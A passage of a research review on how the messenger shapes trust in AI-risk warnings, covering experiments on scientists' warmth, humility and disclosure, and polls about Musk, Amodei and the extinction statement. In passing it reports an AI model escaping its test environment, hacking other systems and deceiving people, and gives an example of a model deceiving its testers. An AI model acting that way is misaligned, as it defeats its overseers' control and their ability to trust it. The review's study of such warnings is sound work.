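The label also doesn't fit every individual. Huang has more admirers than critics, and about half the country doesn't know who Amodei is. People who first learn of Amodei from a news report may well read that he is "the chief executive of Anthropic", and so start with the colder of the two stereotypes. Researchers could easily test whether the same warning seems more honest when it comes from "a founder" or "a scientist" by changing only that word.

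## Experiments that try to make scientists seem warmer

Scientists who want to warn people about AI can choose how they appear and what they say, though they can't do much about the public's opinion of chief executives. Researchers have tested whether scientists seem warmer when they show their faces, speak about themselves, admit what they don't know or explain why they do the work. In most of these experiments, people saw a few photographs, a video or an article and rated the scientist right afterwards.

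A method that makes scientists seem warmer may still not make their warnings more effective. People might find the scientist more pleasant but no more honest, and trust is more closely related to honesty than to pleasantness. They might also find the scientist less competent, or like the scientist more without believing the message. Few of the experiments measured all of these outcomes.

### Showing the scientist's face

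Jarreau, Cancellare and colleagues (2019), in *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists*, showed 1,620 American adults seven Instagram posts each. Some participants saw only scientific objects, such as a bioreactor on a lab bench, posted by scientists with men's or women's names. Others saw the same objects with a smiling man or woman in the picture. These are the average ratings:

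| | Men, objects only | Women, objects only | Men's selfies | Women's selfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 5) | 2.91 | 2.88 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Competence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.51 | 3.47 | 3.64 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.16 | 5.31 | 5.47 | 5.63 |

The selfies made scientists seem a good deal warmer and slightly more trustworthy, but hardly affected their perceived competence. They raised women's perceived warmth more than men's, apparently because participants found the women more attractive. When Jarreau and colleagues held attractiveness constant, men and women in selfies seemed about equally warm, and both still seemed warmer than scientists whose photos showed only objects.

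Participants who saw only objects had to guess how warm the person behind the camera was. The experiment therefore compared a smiling face with no face, so it didn't isolate the effect of the smile. A scientist speaking on television is already visible, and smiling while warning that AI may kill everyone would presumably look strange.

The ratings of 45 scientific occupations didn't show whether friendliness makes a scientist seem more moral. People trusted the scientists in the selfies more, even though the selfies contained no information about their honesty. This is some evidence that a friendly appearance makes a scientist seem more honest, but the increase in trustworthiness was only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

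The women's selfies also made scientists in general seem warmer, with an average rating of 3.52 compared with 3.31 in a control group. Jarreau and colleagues asked how credible the posts were, but reported the answers only as part of a combined enjoyment score, which was about the same for posts with and without a face.

### Speaking in the first person

Ruzi, Lee and Smith (2021), in *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals*, compared scientists who present their own research with presenters who describe somebody else's. They showed each of 515 people a short video about the fictional discovery of a new ant species. In one version, the presenter was "Dr." Jaimie Miller, who talked about "my" work. In another, the same presenter had no title and talked about what "researchers" had found. A third version had only text and pictures.

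On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers rated the scientist 6.04 for expertise and the other presenter 5.67. For trustworthiness, measured with words such as "honest" and "unselfish", the scores were 5.81 and 5.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Presenting one's own work seems to have increased perceived competence more than warmth, and the title may account for part of that.

Viewers found all three videos about equally believable, and their opinions of scientists in general stayed the same. Ruzi and colleagues suggest that seeing one scientist is not enough to change a stereotype, whereas participants in the selfie experiment had seen seven.

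Using the first person had a clearer effect on warmth in writing. In *Constructing and influencing perceived authenticity in science communication* (Saffran, Hu and colleagues, 2020), 432 Americans each read one of five versions of a short report about how people domesticated plants, which used the dating of ancient corn cobs as its example. They then rated the researcher from 1 to 5 on two scales. "Connection" covered respect for the audience and passion for the work, but also knowledge of the subject. "Integrity" included whether the researcher would be swayed by personal gain or influenced by funders and employers, so it comes close to measuring perceived self-interest.

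| Version of the report | Connection | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Usual academic style | 3.93 | 3.13 |
| First person | 4.19 | 3.44 |
| First person, with how the researcher became interested | 4.22 | 3.49 |
| First person, with a past mistake | 4.04 | 3.45 |
| First person, with a remark that later findings may change the picture | 4.07 | 3.16 |

Only the version about how the researcher became interested scored significantly higher than the academic style on both scales. But it scored almost the same as the plain first-person version, so the personal story added very little beyond the use of "I". Admitting a mistake or a possible future revision did not raise scores significantly.

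Readers' politics and education together accounted for 12% of the variation in integrity scores, compared with 2% for the style of the report. Republicans gave lower scores than Democrats. If politics affects how people judge the honesty of a scientist who determines the age of corn cobs, a change of style is unlikely to make a scientist seem much more honest on a disputed subject. Saffran and colleagues did not measure whether readers believed the findings.

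A personal style may work less well for serious subjects. Ruzi and colleagues describe an experiment by Davis and colleagues with two videos about climate change. In one, a scientist told a humorous personal story, and in the other, an unidentified narrator spoke formally, as in a documentary. Viewers liked and believed the formal version more, although the humorous one appealed more to people without a college education. The videos also differed in tone and language, so the personal story may not be why viewers preferred the formal version.

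### Admitting limits

Intellectual humility is awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) report one survey and four experiments, with 2,034 participants in total. In the survey, people who saw scientists as more intellectually humble also tended to find them more trustworthy (r = .62).

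In the first three experiments, people read an article about an invented scientist. One version of the first article quoted a colleague who said that the scientist was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In another version, the colleague said that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". Other cues in the articles pointed the same way, so it is fair to call the two scientists humble and arrogant. Two of the experiments also had a neutral version. Readers rated the scientists' trustworthiness from 1 to 7:

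| Subject of the research | Participants | Humble | Neutral | Arrogant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for long COVID | 317 | 6.43 | 6.17 | 5.62 |
| Talking across political divides | 369 | 6.46 | 5.98 | 5.33 |
| Plant-rich diets and the climate | 371 | 6.28 | not tested | 5.30 |

Arrogance had a larger effect than humility. The arrogant scientist scored clearly below the neutral one in both experiments, while the humble scientist scored significantly above it only in the experiment on political divides. Koetke and colleagues suggest that people already expect scientists to be fairly humble and particularly dislike those who aren't.

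In all three experiments, the humble scientist scored higher than the arrogant one on benevolence, integrity and expertise, so humility did not make the scientists seem less competent. The effect was largest on benevolence and smallest on expertise.

Belief in the research changed much less than trust in the scientist. In the diet experiment, for example, the humble scientist scored almost a full point higher on trustworthiness, but belief in the research was only 0.45 points higher (4.62 against 4.17). People who read about the humble scientist were also more likely to ask for information on changing their diet (36%, compared with 21% of those who read about the arrogant one).

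In these articles, other people vouched for the scientist's humility. A scientist in an interview has to show it, which turned out to be harder. For the last experiment, Koetke and colleagues asked experts on humility how scientists might do this, then gave 679 Americans one of four interviews with a scientist about the benefits of taking a break from social media. In one, the scientist admitted making a wrong prediction and changing their mind. In another, the scientist explained the limits of the methods, and in a third, the limits of the results. The fourth was neutral.

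None of the three approaches clearly raised overall trustworthiness, which had little room to rise because it averaged above 6 out of 7 in every version of the interview. Two of the approaches made people believe the research less. Belief averaged 5.39 for the neutral interview and 5.32 when the scientist admitted to having been wrong, but 5.02 when the scientist explained the limits of the methods and 4.89 when the scientist explained the limits of the results.

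People who learn that a finding may not apply to everyone have good reason to be less sure of it, so lower belief is not necessarily a failure. But scientists who want to be candid about a forecast and also persuade people of it may find that these aims conflict.

The safest approach in this experiment was to talk about one's own past errors, which made the scientist seem humbler and did not reduce belief. Hinton did something similar in Toronto when he admitted to his earlier optimism. The experiment gives little reason to think this made his warning more convincing, but the admission probably did no harm.

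It is unclear how well these results will hold up. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large experiment on trust in climate scientists, reviews earlier attempts to raise that trust and cites only Koetke and colleagues on humility. Many of the studies in the systematic review *The relationship between trust and humility* are about managers and their staff, who know each other far better than newspaper readers know a scientist.

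### Humility and vagueness

A humble scientist can still be precise. For example, a scientist might put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%, say that it used to seem lower, and explain what evidence would bring the figure down again. Other people can examine that claim, and the scientist has made it clear that it may be wrong. A scientist who says only that AI "may pose significant challenges" has said very little and admitted nothing.

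Christiano's estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year is definite in this way. It also means he thinks a takeover that year is unlikely, though a listener who remembers only the word "takeover" might think he is overconfident.

In the experiments by Koetke and colleagues, the humble scientist reported the same findings as the arrogant one, and readers had no reason to think that the humble one had weaker evidence. Only the interviews on methods and results gave readers reasons to doubt the findings, and those were the ones that lowered belief. A scientist who softened a warning by leaving out how likely or how bad the outcome was would be changing the message, which these experiments did not test. Such vagueness could easily be mistaken for humility, since both avoid certainty.

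According to *Preregistration*, communicating uncertainty seems to raise trust in science on average, but some studies have found that it lowers trust, and the studies differ so much in design that it is hard to say why their results conflict.

### Stating motives and values

Besley, O'Hara and Dudo (2019) point out in *Strategic science communication as planned behavior* that trainers commonly encourage scientists to talk about why they do their research. The idea is that a scientist who mentions wanting to help people will seem more caring. Besley and colleagues asked Canadian scientists whether they would be willing to do this, but did not test whether it works.

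Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021), in *When research is me-search*, tested what happens when researchers say their subject affects them personally. In the first of two German experiments, 314 people read a proposal by a "Dr Lohr" to study how people react to queer colleagues at work. In one version, Dr Lohr said they were homosexual and so affected by the research, and in the other they said they weren't. In the second, 307 people read a proposal to study how people perceive vegans, and Dr Lohr was vegan in one version but not in the other.

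In the first experiment, readers rated the affected researcher as somewhat more trustworthy on average (4.92 against 4.66 on a six-point scale). The gain was slightly larger for integrity and benevolence, which Altenmüller and colleagues combined into one score, than for expertise. But readers did not expect the findings to be significantly more credible, and in the second experiment there was no average gain on any of these measures.

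These averages combine opposite reactions. Readers who sympathised with vegans trusted the vegan researcher more than the non-vegan one and expected the findings to be about a third of a standard deviation more credible. Less sympathetic readers trusted the vegan researcher less and expected the findings to be about two-thirds of a standard deviation less credible. Their distrust extended to everyone who studies veganism. Credibility followed a similar pattern in the first experiment, although even its less sympathetic readers were mildly favourable towards LGBTQ issues, so hostile readers might react more strongly.

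In the second experiment, participants were asked what they thought of the researcher's personal involvement. Of those who answered, 48% were negative and 17% were positive. The most common concern was bias. A few thought that personal involvement would make the researcher more motivated or better informed.

This suggests that a personal disclosure in a warning about AI mostly impresses people who already agree. A scientist who says "I have young children and I am frightened for them" may seem sincere to a listener who already worries about AI and overwrought to one who doesn't. But this conclusion is extrapolated from experiments about identity and lifestyle. Dr Lohr had no money at stake beyond a research grant, so the experiments don't show how people would react to a scientist who owns shares in an AI company, or who has given them up to speak freely.

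Suspicion about scientists' motives can be hard to dispel. When *They never appear on TV* asked people in Germany and South Africa what makes a publicly visible scientist trustworthy, some said that such scientists push government agendas or are too close to the spirit of the times. A few gave visibility itself as a reason for distrust. Stating good motives would probably not satisfy these people.

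Appeals to shared values have not worked much better. Gligorić and colleagues used earlier research to design several messages meant to raise American conservatives' trust in scientists. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* reports that none of them raised trust, whether participants identified strongly or weakly as conservative.

The large experiment on climate scientists should provide better evidence. Its organisers chose 20 messages from more than 100 proposals. The chosen messages include a portrait of a scientist who is active in his local community, an interview with an oceanographer who cares about preventing harm, and an explanation that climate science receives relatively little money. The organisers plan to measure competence, integrity, benevolence and openness separately, as well as belief in climate change. They had collected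 no data when they registered the plan in April 2026. Even if the message about money works for climate scientists, AI companies are too well funded to use it.

### Teaching, advocating and warning

Fiske and Dupree advised scientists to teach and share information rather than try to persuade people. The advice fits their finding that people rated teachers and professors as warmer than researchers. But people may find teachers warm because teachers look after children. If so, a researcher who spoke like a teacher would not seem much warmer.

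Following the advice means separating what Jon Agley, a health researcher at Indiana University, calls cognitive and normative claims. Cognitive claims are about what the results are, such as "this model deceived its testers," and normative claims are about what people should do in response, such as "governments should ban such models."

The evidence that normative claims make people think less of scientists is mixed. *Preregistration* cites an experiment by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change their behaviour. But in the study of environmental scientists' activism, campaigning made a climate researcher seem only slightly less competent. There is also some direct support for a more even-handed style. *Preregistration* mentions a study by Hendriks, Janssen and Jucks in which scientists seemed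 more expert when they presented both sides of an argument.

Scientists can lose credibility even if they only describe a danger. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 808 Americans in late 2015. Each read part of a newspaper article in which an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, described the risks of flu, severe weather, marijuana or climate change without recommending any policy. Readers then guessed his politics and rated his credibility on a single score that combined competence with honesty and concern for society.

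Readers thought him more conservative when he wrote about marijuana and more liberal when he wrote about climate change, although on average they placed him near the centre. The fairest comparisons of his credibility are between subjects on which he had the same expertise. As a public health expert, he scored 0.56 points lower on an eight-point scale for marijuana than for flu. As a meteorologist, he scored only 0.08 points lower for climate change than for severe weather, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

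Some of this had to do with politics. Warning about marijuana made Dr Wilson seem more conservative, which raised his credibility with conservatives and lowered it with liberals. Warning about climate change made him seem more liberal, which generally lowered his credibility somewhat with conservatives but did not raise it with liberals. Across the whole sample, however, his perceived politics did not explain why he was less credible on marijuana. People who don't think marijuana is dangerous may have thought less of a scientist who said it was.

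Scientists can therefore lose credibility even when they avoid policy demands, because the warning itself can be controversial. This risk may be somewhat lower for scientists who warn about AI than it was for Dr Wilson on the subject of marijuana, since Republicans and Democrats have so far been about equally worried about AI.

There is less evidence on harsh speech. Besley and colleagues call attacks on opponents' credibility potentially detrimental, but say that evidence that they are unhelpful is lacking. In the closest experiments, by Koetke and colleagues, a scientist portrayed as arrogant showed less respect for other people's views and seemed much less benevolent as a result. That scientist did not insult anyone, so one who calls critics fools would probably seem even less benevolent.

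### Frightening subjects

Most of these results come from topics that don't frighten people. The selfies showed laboratory and field work, the first-person texts and videos were about corn and ants, and the last humility experiment was about taking a break from social media. People may enjoy a friendly scientist when nothing is at stake, but may pay more attention to the evidence when they are told they could die.

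The harm done by arrogance seems the result most likely to apply to AI warnings. It appeared in three fields, including illness and climate change, and people have more reason to dislike arrogance in someone who asks them to accept an alarming claim. However, the long COVID article was about a possible treatment, which is good news rather than a warning. The finding that readers' sympathies determine how they react to a personal disclosure probably also applies, since people already disagree about AI. There is less reason to rely on smiles or humour.

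The closest test on a frightening topic is a reason to be cautious about all the methods. Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science*, studied German adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who trusted scientists more were also more willing to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks and get vaccinated, with correlations between .25 and .67. To find out whether trust was the cause, they showed people ten real statements by scientists about the virus. Eight of the ten had turned out to be correct in one group's set, but only two in the other's.

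The statements changed people's trust considerably. In the first of three experiments, trust averaged 5.0 out of 7 in the group that saw mostly correct statements and 4.3 in the other group. A preliminary study had found that the statements affected perceived benevolence and integrity as well as expertise. But the more trusting group was no more willing to protect itself in any of the experiments, which had 3,761 participants in these two groups combined. In the first, it was slightly less willing to wear masks or get vaccinated. The researchers had suspected that reading about scientists' errors might frighten people into being careful, but they measured fear and found no difference.

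A warm scientist may still be more convincing than a cold one. The participants had lived with the pandemic for at least a year, and most of them probably already knew what they intended to do. The third experiment tried to avoid this problem by describing an imaginary future pandemic, but the virus was similar to COVID-19 and the recommended precautions were the same. Most people know much less about AI catastrophe, so a scientist's character might influence them more on that subject. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they believed a particular warning. Still, raising trust apparently did not change people's behaviour, although the correlations alone would have suggested that it would.

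The table lists the effects of each method. A blank means the researchers did not measure the effect or did not report it separately. "Friendliness" here includes seeming to care about other people.

| Method | Subject | Friendliness | Morality | Competence | Belief in the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a smiling face | Laboratory and field work | Up 0.4 to 0.8 of 5 | Up 0.3 of 7 | No clear change | |
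| Presenting one's own work, not someone else's | A new ant species | | No clear change | Up 0.4 of 7 | No change |
| Writing in the first person about how one became interested | Ancient corn | Up 0.3 of 5, on a mixed scale | Up 0.4 of 5 | | |
| Seeming humble, not arrogant | Long COVID, political divides, diet | Up | Up | Up, but less | Up slightly |
| Admitting a wrong prediction | Social media | Little change | Little change | No change | No change |
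| Explaining the limits of methods or results | Social media | Little change | Little change | No change | Down 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Disclosing a personal stake | Queer colleagues, veganism | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |
| Showing that scientists' statements were mostly right, not wrong | COVID-19 | Up | Up | Up | |

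## What people say about those who warn

In most of the rating studies and experiments, people chose a number on a scale. A few researchers and polling firms have let people explain in their own words what they think of warnings about AI. The answers suggest that people can take a warning seriously while thinking badly of the person who gives it.

### Believing Musk without trusting him

Slingshot Strategies, an American consultancy that runs polls and media campaigns, recorded 1,087 US adults' spoken answers to open-ended questions about AI between 23 March and 3 April 2026 for its report *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). In one question, Slingshot quoted Musk's warnings that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether respondents trusted him "to manage the risks posed by AI".

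Many respondents took the warnings seriously, but a majority (Slingshot's summary gives no exact share) did not trust Musk to manage the risk. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and track record made him better placed than most people to do so. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was warning about AI while building it.

A listener has to decide whether AI is as dangerous as Musk says, whether Musk is being honest, and whether he could and would keep the danger under control. The listener can easily answer yes to one question and no to another. Suppose the manager of a chemical plant announces that one of his tanks may explode. His neighbours might believe him at once and think him honest for saying so, but still want somebody else to take charge of the tank, perhaps because of the warning itself.

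The three judgements affect one another, since people have less reason to believe a warning from someone they think is lying. But trusting a person to control a danger requires much more than thinking them honest. An honest executive might still lack the skill to control AI, or give in to pressure from investors and rivals.

Many polls about AI executives measure something close to who people want in control of AI. According to Johnson's *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026), most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions "in society's best interests". In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine how superhuman AI develops, people's top choices were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations,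 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). The companies developing AI came fourth. People who give these answers may want others in charge because they believe the warnings.

Some people also separated competence from warmth in their spoken answers. When Slingshot asked about Musk's ownership of the chatbot Grok, a 75-year-old woman in New Jersey called him "hugely intelligent" but "self-serving", and said that his "avarice and hubris" outweighed his intelligence. Apparently the same woman said of AI companies in general that many were trying to do good but that profit came first, so they might cut corners on safety. Her low opinion of their motives made AI seem more dangerous to her.

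Companies' actions may affect such opinions more than their statements. Respondents from both parties praised Anthropic's refusal to lift its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One woman told Slingshot Strategies that she was "very impressed by their ethics and morality" and would now be more interested in using Anthropic's model, Claude. Her answer suggests that the refusal helped the company's reputation, although Slingshot had described the refusal in the question. Another respondent brought it up unprompted when Slingshot asked only whether she had strong feelings about any AI company.

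The answers about Musk also need caution. On Slingshot's list, the question about managing risk comes after one in which respondents learned that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. If Slingshot asked the questions in that order, it gave people a strong reason to distrust Musk's control of AI shortly before asking about it. The question about risk also wasn't about whether people believed his warnings, so the finding that many took them seriously depends on how Slingshot interpreted their answers.

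Slingshot has some interest in the subject too. Slingshot Strategies' *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* describes how the firm managed the launch and media strategy of a think tank that promotes regulation to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Slingshot chose the questions and decided which answers to quote, though its interest is no reason to think it misreported the answers.

### Are the warnings marketing?

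Some people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem more powerful. The polling firm Public First asked about this in an online survey of 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. About half thought that AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

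In the same survey, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. So 63% saw at least a moderate risk, more than the share who thought AI leaders were sincere. At least one person in ten therefore saw such a risk without saying that the leaders believe their own warnings. The true number could be much larger, since the published figures don't show how the two answers overlap.

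Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Most people do agree with the leaders about the danger, but they may have got the idea from films, news about AI systems misbehaving, or scientists outside AI companies.

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball presents the idea that AI could destroy humanity as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already doing. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said "vague, hyped-up notions" of extinction serve as "a smokescreen" for "mundane but much more urgent issues". He was commenting, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on a survey of AI researchers that he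 regretted taking part in, not on warnings by companies.

The best evidence against the marketing view comes from people who left the companies. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". He had no obvious reason to flatter his former colleagues, yet he said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He evidently thought the danger was real and his colleagues were honest about it, but he didn't trust the company to control it.

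Amodei, Altman and Musk had also called for AI development to slow down, which is an unusual way to market AI. A skeptic could reply that a slowdown would benefit companies that are already ahead. Both sides could be partly right, since an executive can sincerely fear AI and also notice that the fear makes his company look important. Marketing is a less plausible explanation for warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as professors or researchers who have resigned.

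The 26% may overstate how many people would suspect this unprompted. Public First offered marketing as a possible answer, and some people may have found it plausible without having considered it before. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, survey results on AI depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. It is therefore useful to know what people say when nobody suggests a reason.

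### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed it. A few days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie E and Moss (2023) estimate that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

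Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 other Americans and asked them to explain their answers briefly. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, and could put one explanation in several categories. These are the shares that Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
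| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The main objections were to the claim itself or to its comparison with other dangers. Distrust of the people who signed the statement is not on the list. The researchers gave a separate category to the point that AI has no body, which only two people mentioned, so they would probably have reported distrust if more than a few people had expressed it.

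The published comment that comes closest to criticising the people who warn is "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which questions their judgement, not their honesty. Another respondent complained that "tech giants" don't take responsibility for what they create, and saw this as a reason to sympathise with people who worry about AI. This resembles the answers about Musk, in which people distrusted the companies and took the danger seriously.

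The absence of distrust is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Rethink Priorities describes showing people the statement, but not the names of those who had signed it. People can hardly accuse signatories of self-interest if they don't know who signed. More people might have mentioned motives if they had seen the names of several AI executives below the statement.

The statement's wording also prompted some of the objections. Many people said AI was less serious than nuclear war or pandemics, the two risks the statement compared it to, though Rethink Priorities points out that some of them might still support action on AI. Others mentioned climate change, which wasn't in the statement, so the wording doesn't explain all of these answers. Respondents younger than the median age were more likely to say other problems mattered more (43%, compared with 28% of older respondents).

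Some of the reasons people gave in 2023 for rejecting the warnings look weaker now. One person had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and noted that nothing had happened in the 39 years since. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. People who thought then that AI was too weak to worry about may have changed their minds, and those who still reject the warnings may now have other reasons, including a lower opinion of AI companies.

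People also often don't know why they believe something. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents' explanations may be rationalisations. Someone might reject a warning because they dislike technology executives, but write that climate change is more urgent because that sounds like a better argument. People may also go by whether others like them are worried, and few would give that as their reason. So the messenger may have influenced respondents even if none of them mention it.

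### Warnings by executives and a real incident

Dial tests avoid part of this problem, because participants don't have to explain themselves. They usually turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious, an American consultancy, combined dial tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares two versions of a message in favour of AI safety rules.

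In the July version, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August version, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a story about an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. It involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future risks seem much more plausible.

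This suggests that a concrete example can persuade people who are not swayed by famous names. Anyone who warns about AI can describe something an AI system has already done. Listeners then need to rely less on the speaker's character, though they still have to believe the story.

It is less clear that the executives themselves were the problem, because Engagious didn't compare their warnings with the same warnings from other people, such as professors. Conservatives may have distrusted the three men, or they may have found the idea of an AI catastrophe too far-fetched no matter who described it. Engagious attributes the July result mainly to the lack of a real example.

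The difference between liberals and conservatives doesn't settle this either, since liberals may have agreed with the executives in July because they were already more worried about AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, but the more recent figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* are 61% and 44%. The gap was smaller in Public First's survey, where 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

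Between the two rounds, Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with the argument that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. Its summary doesn't include the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small. Engagious was also trying to develop a persuasive message, so the tests are more useful as a source of ideas than as a measurement of public opinion.

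In the first round, participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. People may therefore want controls on AI companies even if the executives' most serious warnings don't convince them. But some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

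## Experiments that vary who speaks about AI risk

When Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident, the speaker and the content changed together. To find out how much the speaker matters, researchers would have to give randomly assigned groups the same warning, word for word, and attribute it to a different speaker for each group, such as a professor, a researcher at an AI company, a researcher who has resigned from one, or a chief executive.

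The researchers would then measure how moral, friendly, competent and self-interested each messenger seemed, how likely participants thought an AI catastrophe was, and which policies they supported. If the chief executive seemed less honest than the professor and fewer people believed him, that would be good evidence that a cold image weakens a warning. If people believed him just as much despite this, his image would matter little. Another group would read no warning, so that the researchers could measure how much a warning changes people's views regardless of who gives it.

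No published experiment on AI catastrophe seems to have done all this, but several have done part of it.

### The same text from scientists or from the news

The closest experiment about AI is Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They recruited 2,142 Americans through the survey website Prolific and randomly divided them into five groups of about 430. One group read nothing. Two groups read a favourable paragraph about AI and the environment, in which AI could reduce energy use in buildings, and two read an unfavourable one, in which putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. For each paragraph, one group read that the information came from scientists and the other that it came from a news article, with almost no other difference in wording.

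Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of the group that read nothing:

| Text and question | From scientists | From the news |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable text: AI's effect on the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable text: AI's effect on the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Unfavourable text: AI's effect on humanity | −10.1 | −10.9 |
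| Unfavourable text: support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +7.6 | +3.3 |

The content of the texts changed people's opinion of AI's environmental effect by roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation, while the source changed it by less than a twentieth. Brodeur and colleagues compared the two sources on 14 questions for each text and found only one significant difference, in how much people wanted a fridge with AI. With that many comparisons, chance alone would usually produce one or two significant differences.

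This is surprising because people trust scientists much more than the news media. In the group that read nothing, trust in information from scientists averaged 74 out of 100, and trust in the news media averaged 47. If trust in the source strongly affected belief, the scientists should have been more persuasive.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. On support for stricter rules, the scientists' version of the unfavourable text did better by 4.3 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance or a real difference too small to detect with 430 people per group. The texts also identified their source only by a few words, such as "the scientists note" or "the news notes", with no face, name or employer. Many participants may have assumed that the news article was reporting what scientists had found. Brodeur and colleagues list the messenger's perceived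 credibility among their outcomes but give no results for it, so it is unclear whether participants thought one source was more honest than the other.

Energy use is also a weak stand-in for catastrophe. Readers can't check whether AI will take over within three years the way they can check how much electricity Ireland uses, so a warning of catastrophe depends more on the speaker's judgement and honesty. A company researcher who gives such a warning may also own shares in the company, whereas scientists and journalists have no obvious stake in how much electricity AI uses. And to believe a warning of catastrophe, readers have to accept that they may die, which they don't have to do to believe a claim about electricity use.

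Still, other experiments have had similar results. Brodeur and colleagues describe a study by Hafner and colleagues in which advice about home heating came from four kinds of messenger, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger did not affect people's choices, but the way the advice presented the options did.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested a larger difference between sources. Participants read a message about a public policy, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The researchers randomly attributed it to an AI model, a human expert or no one. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the messages changed the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average. The label made no difference to this effect, Hedrih reports, although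 most participants believed it.

The design is a good model for a test of AI warnings. The researchers measured support for the policy before and after the message, and asked participants how accurate the message seemed and what they thought of its supposed author. But they chose policies on which people had weak opinions, because such people are easier to persuade. Many people already have an opinion, if only from films, about whether AI could destroy humanity.

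### Talks, videos and news articles

Researchers have also tested real warnings. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks. The study used ten news articles and videos, including a video of Musk's warnings, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Fifty American or Dutch participants saw each item and estimated, before and after, the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Across all 500 participants, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and it rose more after videos than after articles.

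The CNN clip seemed to work especially well. One reader of Otto's summary suggested that this was because Hawking had a reputation as a genius and, unlike Musk, was not politically divisive. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, watched the clip and found several problems with this explanation. Most of the clip, from 1:20 to the end at 5:51, is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very fluently. The clip also mentions Musk, and a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect.

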